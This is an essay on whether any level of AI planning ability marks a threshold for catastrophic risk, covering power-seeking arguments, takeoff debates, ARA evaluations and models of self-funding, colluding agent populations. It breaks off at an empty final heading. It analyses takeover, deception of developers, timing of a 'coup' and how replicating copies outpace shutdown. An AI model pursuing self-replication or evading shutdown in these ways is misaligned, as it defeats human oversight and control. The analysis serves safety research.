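# Whether any threshold in agentic planning marks the onset of catastrophic danger

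## Agentic planning and the meanings of "threshold"

An AI agent is a computer system that acts to pursue goals with little direction from people, such as a program that writes and tests software or one that drives a car. Agents vary by degree in how well they plan. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how the danger of a worldwide catastrophe grows as planning improves. Some expect it to grow smoothly, while others expect it to change in kind at a critical point, such as when an agent can pay for its own computers, improve its own design or work without any human input. AI companies already tie some of their precautions to named levels of ability, which they call thresholds. The word has at least four meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer means.

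### What counts as agentic planning

The term "agentic planning" comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which analyses the case for fearing that AI agents will take power from humanity. A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. The traveller understands how actions lead to results (for example, that boarding a flight requires a ticket), uses this understanding to predict the result of each available action, and picks actions whose results serve the objective well.

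AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner. So does MuZero, which learns a model of a game and then plans with it. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not count, because they tend towards certain outcomes without evaluating possible futures. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, follows flexible strategies over long stretches, but Carlsmith could not tell whether it represents their long-term consequences. He was equally unsure about GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a person gives it. GPT-3 can write an excellent business plan on request, but that is not enough to qualify, because an agentic planner has to choose its outputs based on what they will bring about.

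People can settle such cases without inspecting a system's internals, because under Carlsmith's standard a system qualifies if it works enough like a planner that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a new class of agents that developers build from language models by adding memory, tools and support for reasoning. A software agent that works through a long task, notices a failed step and tries another route is much easier to classify by this standard than GPT-3 was.

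The definition also does not require long-term goals, a capacity for self-modification or any means of acting beyond answering questions. Several simple programs can qualify together even if none of them does alone. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its strategy with one program to propose plans, one to predict their earnings, one to predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one to break them into tasks.

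Planning of this kind comes in degrees. Pulling a hand off a hot stove involves barely any planning, while designing a part for a particle collider involves a great deal. Carlsmith describes a spectrum between them with many dimensions, including how sophisticated an agent's model is and how flexible its plans are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having an effect on the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo plans superbly in Go but cannot plan about anything else, so a single number would misdescribe its ability. Treating "planning ability" as a single quantity is therefore a simplification, though one that is hard to avoid when asking how danger varies with it.

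### Why planning might lead to catastrophe

Power is useful for many goals. An agent with more money, more computing hardware or more time before anyone switches it off has more options, and is more likely to find one that suits its objective. An agent that plans well and has a good enough picture of its situation can notice this. Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The trainers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them, but the agents learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. It is unclear, as Carlsmith admits, how much planning those agents did, and the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

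The worry is that a capable agent with the wrong objective, unlike other technologies, might work against the people trying to repair the damage it does. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not act against the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith confines this worry to systems that combine agentic planning, as described above, with advanced capability and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Strategic awareness means having a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. An agent with strategic awareness could predict what would happen if it resisted being switched off about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.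 AlphaGo has no strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He grants that training sometimes gives agents goals their designers did not want. For example, an agent meant to open chests with keys learned to hoard keys. But he argues that no known case comes near the degree of misdirection the third claim requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

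Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. People refrain from seeking power partly because it is so hard to get. Few set out to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Better planning makes power easier to get, and to that extent raises the danger. But it does not determine what an agent values, and Thorstad's bank robbery example applies here. Carlsmith also says that power-seeking arises from capabilities, objectives and circumstances acting together.

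If so, ability alone is unlikely to provide a clean dividing line. Such a line would have to be both necessary and sufficient for danger, so that every AI system above it was dangerous and every system below it was safe. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the battery may be flat. A downpour is enough to wet a lawn, so it is sufficient, but it isn't necessary because a sprinkler would also work. In a footnote, Carlsmith writes that he has yet to hear a good threshold that is both, and is "skeptical that one exists". His own three properties are closer to necessary conditions than sufficient ones, and he accepts that some systems with them would not be very threatening.

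The footnote doesn't rule out a steep rise in danger over a narrow range of planning ability. A drug may kill very few people at ten milligrams and most people at twelve, even if there is no dose above which everyone dies and below which everyone survives. Asking whether planning ability is similar requires a notion of probability.

### Catastrophe and the risk curve

From here on, catastrophe means harm from the actions of AI agents that sets back human civilisation worldwide, up to and including extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Carlsmith writes more narrowly about existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades failures of control by their severity and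 how hard they are to stop. The lowest grade is "deviation", such as the case of an AI system that deleted a database despite an instruction not to modify the code. Next is "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage that people can eventually contain, and then "strict" loss of control, which is total and permanent. The study plots twelve concrete scenarios from the literature, eight of them bounded and four strict. Catastrophe as defined here includes strict loss of control and the worst bounded cases, so humanity could recover from some catastrophes.

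The risk curve plots the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period, say ten years, against planning ability, with all other conditions held constant. These conditions include the agents' objectives, their number, the systems they can reach and the strength of the defences against them. Nobody has measured this curve. Different conditions give different curves, and the same agents under stricter permissions would presumably sit on a lower one. In practice, ability and conditions change together, so a sudden run of accidents could come from a change in either.

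Much of the argument between Carlsmith and Thorstad is about how large the risk is. Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. The argument about thresholds is mostly about whether the risk rises sharply at some point or gradually as agentic planning improves. Either is possible whether the overall risk is low or high.

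### Four things called a threshold

An analogy with a reservoir behind a dam helps distinguish the four meanings. The water level represents planning ability, and a flood in the town below represents catastrophe. The risk curve gives the chance of a flood at each water level.

Suppose first that the dam is concrete and forty metres high. With the lake at 39 metres, storms hardly ever push water over the top. At 40.5 metres, almost any storm does. The chance of a flood goes from slight to near certain within a metre and a half. This is a steep rise, meaning that risk climbs much faster over a narrow range than it does before or after. Here the spilling water does not wear away the concrete, the flood stops when the storm does, and the town can drain its streets and lower the lake. How steep a curve looks depends on the units of the horizontal axis. If ability is measured by the length of task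 an agent can complete, going from 100 hours to 200 is ten times as big a step as going from 10 to 20. If it is measured in doublings of that length, the steps are equal, so a curve that looks steep on one scale can look gentle on the other.

An earth dam can fail differently. A weak trickle over the top dries up in the grass, but a stronger one cuts a channel, which carries more water and so gets cut deeper. The runaway point is where the flow begins to feed its own growth. Anything that copies itself can have a similar point. If each copy of a program leads on average to 0.9 new copies before someone deletes it, 1,000 copies shrink to about 120 after twenty rounds, while at 1.1 they grow to about 6,700. One candidate for a runaway point in AI is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an agent's ability to fund and create copies of itself and adapt to obstacles without human help.

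A system can have a runaway point without a sudden change in its risk curve. Suppose a repair crew closes almost every breach in a dam when the lake is low, and slightly fewer with each extra metre of water. The chance of a flood then rises gradually, even though every serious breach keeps widening itself until the crew arrives. A runaway process can also be reversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales in a self-reinforcing spiral that took about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes, before people stepped in and restored stability.

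Modellers do not always distinguish a steep rise from a runaway point. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people losing their skills as they come to depend on AI, and reports a "critical threshold" at an AI capability of about 0.85 on a scale that ends at 1. The modellers located this threshold by finding where human skill fell fastest. In the underlying equations, the state in which people keep their skills stays stable until capability reaches 1, though chance variation tips individuals into dependence earlier. The 0.85 therefore marks the steepest part of a curve, although a self-feeding process helps to make it steep.

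Suppose storms at the reservoir vary so widely in size that each extra metre of water adds about the same small amount to the chance of a flood. Silt settles at a constant rate around the only gate that can lower the lake, until one day the gate no longer opens. From then on nobody can bring the lake down, and sooner or later a storm big enough to cause a flood will come. The town has passed a point of no return, after which people can no longer reverse what has happened, even though the water has not risen, the risk curve has no bend and no process is reinforcing itself. This point is a moment in time, and the water level alone would not reveal it. It also depends on the equipment available, since a town with powerful pumps would reach it later or never.

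Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* discusses the same gap between losing the power to act and suffering the harm. It argues that the date that matters is the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, possibly years before any AI system holds political power. Kokotajlo adds that they might lose this influence gradually over several years rather than on one day. Stix and colleagues likewise call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. If they are right, people may lose influence or control over AI without any identifiable point at which they lost it.

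Finally, the water company might paint a mark at 30 metres and order its staff to open the gate whenever the lake reaches it. The water behaves the same at 31 metres as at 29. The mark is a decision line, a level people choose to trigger a change in precautions.

The planetary boundaries, a well-known example from environmental science, are limits on human pressure on the Earth. Biermann and Kim (2020) define them as values chosen at a safe distance from dangerous levels or tipping points. Critics have often mistaken the boundaries for the tipping points themselves. *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017), written by three of the framework's main authors, rejects this reading. They assume that most of the processes involved have no global tipping point, and where the evidence favours one, they do not put the boundary there.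 Crossing a boundary can also be reversible. The world passed the boundary for ozone loss in the late 1980s and returned within it after governments phased out the chemicals responsible.

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are also decision lines, though their wording can suggest more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy in which reaching a threshold signals both "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. The need for stronger safeguards is a rule the company sets for itself, while the increase in risk is a factual claim that could be true whether risk rises gradually or steeply.

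Companies have drawn decision lines for planning ability, but it is unsettled whether any level of that ability also brings a steep rise in the risk curve, a runaway point or a point of no return. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities would lead to loss of control, or on the level at which any of them would become critical. Writers who expect a critical point usually start from a runaway process, in which agents that fund, copy or improve themselves set off self-sustaining growth. They then infer a steep rise, a point of no return or both, but the earth dam and the flash crash show that neither necessarily follows. Writers who expect smooth growth reject the steep rise, but they can accept that some processes run away and that some losses are permanent. Carlsmith's case for serious danger assumes neither a sudden leap in AI capability nor an explosive feedback loop.

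## The view that risk rises smoothly with planning ability

The view that danger grows smoothly combines two claims. The first is that agents get better at planning gradually over time. The second is that each small improvement adds only modestly to the chance of catastrophe. Either could be true without the other. Planning ability might improve slowly for a decade until one last small gain makes it dangerous, or it might improve suddenly without adding much risk. Most of the debate has been about progress over time, discussed as "takeoff", the transition from AI at roughly today's level to systems far more capable than people.

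*Continuity Assumptions* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, explains the view with two drawings of a cliff. One is a mathematical step, which jumps from low to high with nothing in between. The other looks the same from a distance, but close up it is a very steep slope with a point at every height. Kulveit suspects that much of the disagreement in the field stems from which drawing people have in mind. Those who picture the step divide AI systems into weak ones, which are harmless but no help in making AI safe, and strong ones, which could help but would kill everyone by default. Those who picture the slope expect systems in between, such as one that outdoes people in some field but is still bad at planning how to kill everyone, or one that clumsily tries to deceive its developers.

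### Why expect a slope

Planning requires several skills. To finish a month-long software project, an agent has to split the work into parts, keep track of what it has done, notice mistakes and judge when a plan has failed, and it can be good at some of these while poor at others. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the takeoff debate, explains why technologies with many parts tend to advance smoothly. Each part may start working quite abruptly, but a product with some parts missing is usually still of some use, and it becomes more useful as parts are added. If engineers can do something well after a year, they can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years.

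Guns improved gradually. The first ones were worse than crossbows, and the fifteenth-century arquebus hit harder than a crossbow but fired more slowly and much less accurately. Powered flight came more suddenly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between flying and not flying. A nuclear bomb missing one essential element would have been mostly useless. AI attracts too much money and talent for neglect to cause a sudden jump in planning ability, so a jump would happen only if planning, like the bomb, did not work at all until the last piece was in place. Agents already in use finish some long tasks and fail at others, which suggests that planning in general does not depend on a last piece in this way, though a particular planning skill might.

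The chance of catastrophe also depends on much more than one agent's ability. People run many systems at once, for different purposes and with different permissions, and the defences against them vary widely in quality. Suppose a hundred companies each have a network that an agent could break into once its planning passed some exact level. If that level differs between companies, the number of break-ins rises gradually as agents improve, even though each network becomes vulnerable abruptly. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher best known for defending continuous takeoff, expects failure to look roughly like this. He describes many systems whose aims differ somewhat from people's gaining more and more power, rather than a single system suddenly taking over.

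Such averaging fails if the sudden jumps in risk coincide. A million copies of one model gain a new skill on the same day, and companies that run the same software share its vulnerabilities. A smooth curve can also come from uncertainty about where a jump lies. If risk jumps at a single level of ability but nobody knows which, a careful forecaster will spread the probability over many levels, and the forecast will rise gradually even though the actual risk does not.

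The view is appealing in practice because it implies that people could learn from small failures before they face large ones. Kulveit imagines a developer that trains a large model while constantly testing it on "tripwires", tasks that reveal whether it can deceive. If ability grows continuously, the developer will at some point have a model that can deceive, but only poorly, rather than one that goes from hopeless at deception to deadly in a single training step. Researchers could then test remedies on a real case, which may also convince people who doubted the problem. People would also get more than one attempt at alignment, the task of giving AI systems aims that match human ones. They could align a system about as capable as themselves and then work with it to align the next.

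### What past technologies suggest

The main historical evidence comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, a single advance delivers. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine raised it by twelve, that would be a twelve-year discontinuity. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

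Jumps of more than about ten years of progress were rare on measures that people cared about. When AI Impacts published its analysis, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but it had not finished searching. The analysis excluded first appearances. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress by this measure but is not a change people cared about.

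Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology, so AI Impacts starts from a very low probability that any given technology will make one, and asks whether AI is special enough to deserve a higher probability. One argument that it is special is that humans are closely related to chimpanzees but achieve vastly more, so a small improvement in the brain may have brought an enormous gain. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so its slow progress there shows little about what a deliberate effort would find. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets people pool their ideas, than to individual cleverness.

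Another argument for a sudden jump is that a developer that has built one capable system can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts does not see how copying could create a jump, though it can magnify one that has already happened. All software can be copied, and when a new audio player spreads to millions of machines, it replaces one on each that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts also doubts that using AI to improve AI would cause a jump, because feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate.

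I would put moderate weight on this.

The count covers jumps in performance, not in harm, so it supports the claim that ability grows gradually but provides little evidence about how risk changes with ability. It also sets a high bar for a large jump, given how fast AI moves. An advance worth three years of earlier progress would not count as large but could still catch everyone unprepared. AI Impacts itself calls the question open.

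How sudden a gain looks can also depend on the choice of axis. Language models have shown sudden gains in particular skills during training, and the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero seemed to leap past human players. Kulveit notes that the leap in Go looks much less pronounced when progress is plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date.

### Continuous does not mean slow

Christiano's version of continuous takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. He describes AI as "another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as expecting AI that makes the world economy grow by 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100 per cent, probably years earlier. The essay adds that a continuous takeoff may reach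 human-level AI sooner than a sudden one, because moderately capable systems already speed up the research.

The philosopher Will MacAskill also expects progress to be gradual but very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. In a later comment, MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a much larger acceleration a probability of 10 to 20 per cent.

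One reader of Kulveit's essay asked how continuity would help if a new kind of AI went from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that the developer would still choose whether to continue training past human level, and could stop if it had fast enough oversight, perhaps because an earlier small disaster had made it cautious. The reader thought a year or two more likely than a day, but expected people to waste that time too, since the safety problems are hard and competition would rule out a pause. Continuity helps only if people can notice each change and respond before the next one, and a smooth rise in risk can still be too fast for that.

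### Continuous does not mean safe

Suppose planning ability comes in equal levels, and each level triples the chance of catastrophe over ten years, starting from 0.01 per cent at level 0. The chance is then 0.03, 0.09, 0.27, 0.81, 2.4, 7.3 and 21.9 per cent at levels 1 to 7. No level is special, because every step multiplies the risk by the same factor. Yet the step from level 6 to level 7 adds about twice as much risk as all the earlier steps combined.

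A good safety record would give little reassurance about the next level. A world that spent ten years at each level from 0 to 6 would have about an 89 per cent chance of getting through those seventy years without a catastrophe, and would then face a chance of more than one in five of having one in the next decade, at level 7. The chance can't keep tripling, because two more steps would take it past 100 per cent. The curve therefore has to level off, so even a smooth curve has a steepest stretch. It matters whether agents cross that stretch in one modest upgrade or over many, and whether smaller accidents become more common along the way.

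Kulveit says that "continuity does not imply safety" and describes ways that gradual progress could still end badly. Researchers might align each human-level system almost perfectly, and people might still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. Or the systems might faithfully carry out the confused moral ideas of the early twenty-first century and fill the future with things of little value. A sudden takeoff would happen in a world much like the present one, but with gradual change, politics and daily life may look so different by the time the most capable systems arrive that today's intuitions are a poor guide.

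### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MacAskill objected in a review on Twitter that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argues that people have to align or control a system slightly below human level, then use its help with one at human level, and so on, rather than align a superintelligence without such help. He thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to see little or no value in a gradual ramp-up. MacAskill still puts existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition.

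Clara Collier similarly complains in *More Was Possible*, her *Asterisk* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that different stories of AI takeover call for different research and policies. The book's defenders deny that its argument needs a jump in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the book's central story does not undergo explosive self-improvement. Max Harms adds in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the story deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much. Collier replied to Harms that the story still requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

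*I enjoyed most of IABIED* points out that assuming superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's would support a similar conclusion, even without any jump in ability. The essay expresses doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this assumption. But it would be false if human-level systems existed for several years before superintelligence, because people would have studied them and used them for safety work.

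Rob Bensinger, in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, argues that smooth growth in ability need not bring smooth growth in real-world power. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is big enough to overthrow him. Tests of the general while his army is too small for a coup reveal little about how he will behave once it is big enough.

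The general's odds of a successful coup may well rise smoothly as his army grows, but his behaviour need not change smoothly. If he waits until the odds reach 90 per cent, the ruler sees none of the small early failures, at odds of 20 or 50 per cent, that the continuity view depends on. Planning ability differs in this way from, for example, the strength of a poison, because a good planner can choose when to act.

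Holders of the continuity view can reply that such patience is itself a skill, so agents that are bad at judging their odds or hiding their intentions are likely to try too early or give themselves away. Bensinger answers that even if the ruler catches a weak general wondering whether a coup would succeed, whatever the ruler does to stop those thoughts also has to work on a strong general, in circumstances nobody has tested.

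Kulveit also proposes keeping the world in a state where no single AI system can kill everyone, however capable such systems become. Other forces able to oppose a dangerous system would then grow stronger alongside it. A commenter doubted that this is realistic, because defenders would have to protect against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids and many other threats, some of which may be easier to carry out than to stop. The commenter added that defenders would have to obey laws and might not trust their own AI systems with military computers, while a rogue system would face neither constraint.

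Bensinger also doubts that anyone should be confident of smooth progress, because trend lines tend to hold for a few years until a new trend replaces them, and finding a smooth measure afterwards does not help with forecasting. Christiano himself gave a sudden takeoff a probability of 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise it to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost the bet.

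### Catastrophe without a planning machine

A separate objection is that AI systems that plan poorly can still contribute to catastrophe if people do the planning for them. An intelligence agency could use a system that is far better than people at hacking and persuasion but pursues no goals of its own. The agency could choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to answer countermeasures, then have the system carry out the plan. If the agency's leaders used it to seize permanent control over everyone else, the outcome would be as catastrophic for humanity as if the system had planned the takeover itself. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, needed no planning ability because its makers had spent years planning the attack.

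If this is right, catastrophe does not require a machine that can plan, and some risk exists even at zero planning ability. The example does not refute Carlsmith, because his conditions concern AI systems that seek power for themselves. But it means that a low score on a planning test does not prove a system is safe, and that dangerous systems could arrive earlier than a focus on autonomous agents would suggest.

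One reply is that the agency and its system together count as a planner. Carlsmith already allows several simple programs to count jointly as a planner, and it would be odd to exclude a group that includes people. Planning would then still be necessary, but the AI might not be the part that does it. Whether people or the AI do the planning still matters for prevention. Human conspirators have to communicate with one another and with the system, which gives investigators evidence to find, whereas an autonomous agent's plans may leave none. Governments can also use ordinary law enforcement and limits on access against human conspirators.

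Planning ability also affects how much harm the conspirators can do. A person can direct only so many systems at once, and each improvement in the systems' planning lets that person direct more of them with less attention. The share of the plan that people supply can shrink gradually, from every step to none.

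## Self-sustaining operation as a threshold

A company or a customer pays for the computers that most AI agents run on, and an agent stops when the payments do. An agent that earned more than it cost to run could pay for its own computers and spend the surplus on a second copy of itself, which could help pay for a third. Some AI safety researchers think serious danger begins at this point, even if the agent plans hardly any better than one that falls just short. The threshold also looks exact. If a suitable computer rents for a dollar an hour, an agent that makes $1.01 an hour can keep running indefinitely, but one that makes 99 cents eventually runs out of money.

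### The ARA threshold

In 2023 ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to make this idea testable. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines ARA by four abilities: making money, using it to obtain more computing power, installing itself on new systems and improving itself there, and recognising when a strategy is failing and trying another. The definition allows for degrees, because an agent is capable of ARA "to the extent that" it can do all four without help.

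The list omits breaking out of the developer's computers. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if someone stole or leaked a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The later RepliBench tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues do include taking the weights, along with staying on a computer for long periods.

The main reason to draw a line at ARA is that beyond it, people can no longer say with confidence what an agent could not do. Evaluators can form a fair idea of what one agent might achieve in a week on a machine they control. If the agent can multiply outside human control, they have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years. The copies might train more capable successors, learn to design biological weapons, or commit fairly crude crimes, such as blackmail, on an enormous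 scale. This argument doesn't require a steep rise in risk, because the risk could grow gradually while people's ability to estimate its upper limit fell quite suddenly.

An ARC Evals researcher sketched a more concrete version of the threshold the same year. The agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with a computer, internet access, a modest sum of money and a copy of its own weights and supporting software. To meet the threshold, it has to earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install working copies of itself and deal with whatever goes wrong. It has to combine these steps well enough that each copy starts with about as much as the original had, and it has to become plausibly resilient to shutdown attempts.

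No laboratory can check whether an agent would evade the police for years or accumulate billions of dollars, so the researcher made four simplifying assumptions. An agent that can go from one copy to a few is assumed to be able to go to many. Its resilience only has to be plausible. It only has to cope with moderate changes in the world, roughly what a year might bring. And wherever a realistic test would be dangerous, illegal or impractical, the testers assume that circumstances favour the agent. All four assumptions make the threshold easier to reach, so a developer is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous agent.

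The researcher called this a rough attempt, like a talk at a lab meeting, and asked whether the difficulty was about right. Judging a single agent against it would be expensive and require many debatable decisions. The researcher therefore suggested that developers use sets of simpler tasks and keep every model below some pass rate, such as half, on the harder ones. That pass rate would serve as a decision threshold, set well below the level at which anyone expected disaster.

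Because of the simplifying assumptions, an agent could also meet the ARA threshold without reaching a runaway point. The test mostly measures whether an agent can pay for and install copies of itself. Whether those copies would multiply in the world depends just as much on how quickly people find them and shut them down, which the test hardly measures.

### A model of a population that pays for itself

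A simple model shows how the two sides combine. Suppose each copy earns *y* a month and costs *c* to run, a new copy costs *K* to set up, and people shut down a share *h* of the copies every month. Each copy then saves *y* − *c* a month, which pays for (*y* − *c*)/*K* of a new one. The population therefore grows each month by

(*y* − *c*)/*K* − *h*.

Suppose each copy of an AI agent earns $1,100 a month and costs $1,000 a month to run, and a new copy costs $2,000. The $100 surplus pays for a twentieth of a new copy, so copying adds 5 per cent to the population each month. If people shut down 4 per cent of copies a month, the population grows by 1 per cent a month, and 1,000 copies become about 1,430 in three years. With 6 per cent shut down each month, the population instead falls to about 700 over the same period.

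The population runs away only if *y* is greater than *c* + *hK*. This threshold is higher than the point where the agent starts to earn more than it costs, because the surplus also has to replace the copies that people shut down. If people shut down 4 per cent of copies each month, a copy has to earn $1,080, and at 6 per cent it has to earn $1,120. A copy earning $1,050 covers its own costs, but a population of such copies dies out at either rate. The table gives the number of copies after three years, starting from 1,000.

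| Monthly earnings per copy | 4% shut down a month | 6% shut down a month | 10% shut down a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,050 | 580 | 280 | 60 |
| $1,100 | 1,430 | 700 | 160 |
| $1,200 | 8,100 | 4,100 | 1,000 |
| $1,300 | 43,000 | 22,000 | 5,800 |

Growth just past the runaway point is slow. At 1 per cent a month, 1,000 copies would take about 58 years to become a million, which leaves defenders plenty of time to improve. But a small increase in earnings shortens that time sharply. An agent that makes $1,300 instead of $1,100 earns only 18 per cent more, but with 4 per cent of copies shut down each month, its population grows by 11 per cent a month and reaches a million in five and a half years. The growth rate rises linearly with earnings, while the number of copies after three years rises more and more steeply.

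Planning ability affects several of these quantities. An agent that plans better may earn more, set up copies more cheaply and be harder to catch. But defenders largely decide *h*, and they can also raise *K*, for example by requiring companies that rent out computers to check who their customers are. Whether a given agent is past the runaway point can therefore depend on how careful defenders are.

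Luck also matters when there are only a few copies. If each copy has a 5 per cent chance per month of producing another and a 4 per cent chance of being shut down, the population grows on average, but a lone copy and all its descendants will still die out four times in five. Starting with ten copies lowers that chance to about 11 per cent. A single escaped agent's line would therefore probably die out in conditions where a population of a thousand would grow, although people who kept releasing new agents would eventually start a line that lasted.

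Earnings would probably not stay fixed either. Long before an agent can copy itself without permission, a business could permit its agents to do so. They would rent more servers and start new copies for as long as a copy earned more than it cost, while the owners kept the profits and the power to switch them off. Competition between such businesses would push *y* down towards *c*. Rogue agents offering the same services would then have no money left to replace the copies they lost, and their numbers would fall by about *h* a month.

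Rogue agents could avoid this competition by turning to crime, or by stealing computing power, which would bring *c* and *K* close to zero. But theft gives the victims a reason to look for the thief, so *h* would presumably rise. The lawful businesses may also be unsafe, since owners who depend on their agents for income may gradually stop supervising them. Outsiders would also have no clear moment to object, because every step would look like an ordinary business decision.

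### Agents that help one another

In the model above, copies gain no ability by working together, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if agents can pool their efforts. They model a population whose members break into computers to add new members. When each agent works alone, their result matches the one above. If a successful attempt adds κ members on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members each round, it grows only if a lone agent's chance of success is greater than μ/κ.

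When the agents work together, a larger group has a better chance of success. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work, and also solves a fixed share of the cases that had still resisted. If *N* agents do *N* times the work of one, the chance that the group fails falls as a power of its size:

1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β).

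Here *p*(*N*) is the success rate of a group of *N* agents, *p*₀ is the rate testers measured in a group of *N*₀ agents, and β is how much the agents gain from collaborating. The population grows once *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ, so there is a critical number of agents. A smaller group shrinks and a larger one grows, even though no individual agent has improved. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

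In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent, when the population would need 20 per cent to grow. Collaboration helps very little (β is 0.035), and doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. Even so, the critical number needed for growth is only about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents, found that they could not sustain themselves and then deployed a thousand would have passed that number without training a better model.

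This threshold is in the number of agents, which the risk curve holds fixed. Crossing it would move the whole curve, much as a sudden weakening of the defences would. The group size needed still depends on planning ability. With β and the required success rate unchanged, the formula gives a critical number of about 136 if a lone agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 29 at 10 per cent and 6 at 15 per cent. The number falls steadily as agents get better, and no level of ability stands out until 20 per cent, where one agent is enough.

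Growth near the critical number is slow here too. Suppose the population loses a fifth of its members each round, and a successful round adds one new member for every existing one. A population of 1,000 then grows by about 2 per cent a round. By the time it reaches 10,000, it is growing by about 8 per cent a round, because a larger group succeeds more often. Unlike in the simpler model, the growth rate rises with the population, so waiting makes the defenders' task harder.

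Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for thinking, not a forecast, and several of its assumptions favour growth. It assumes that computers worth breaking into never run short and that a large population of agents is no easier to detect than a small one. If larger populations attracted more attention, growth would stop at some ceiling, or might never start. The model also assumes that the agents can divide the work without getting in one another's way.

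Nobody knows whether any existing group of agents is near a critical number. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on how groups perform at hacking-related tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories raise the number of agents step by step in controlled settings, measure how the success rate changes, and repeat this for each new model.

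### Whether anyone could put a stop to it

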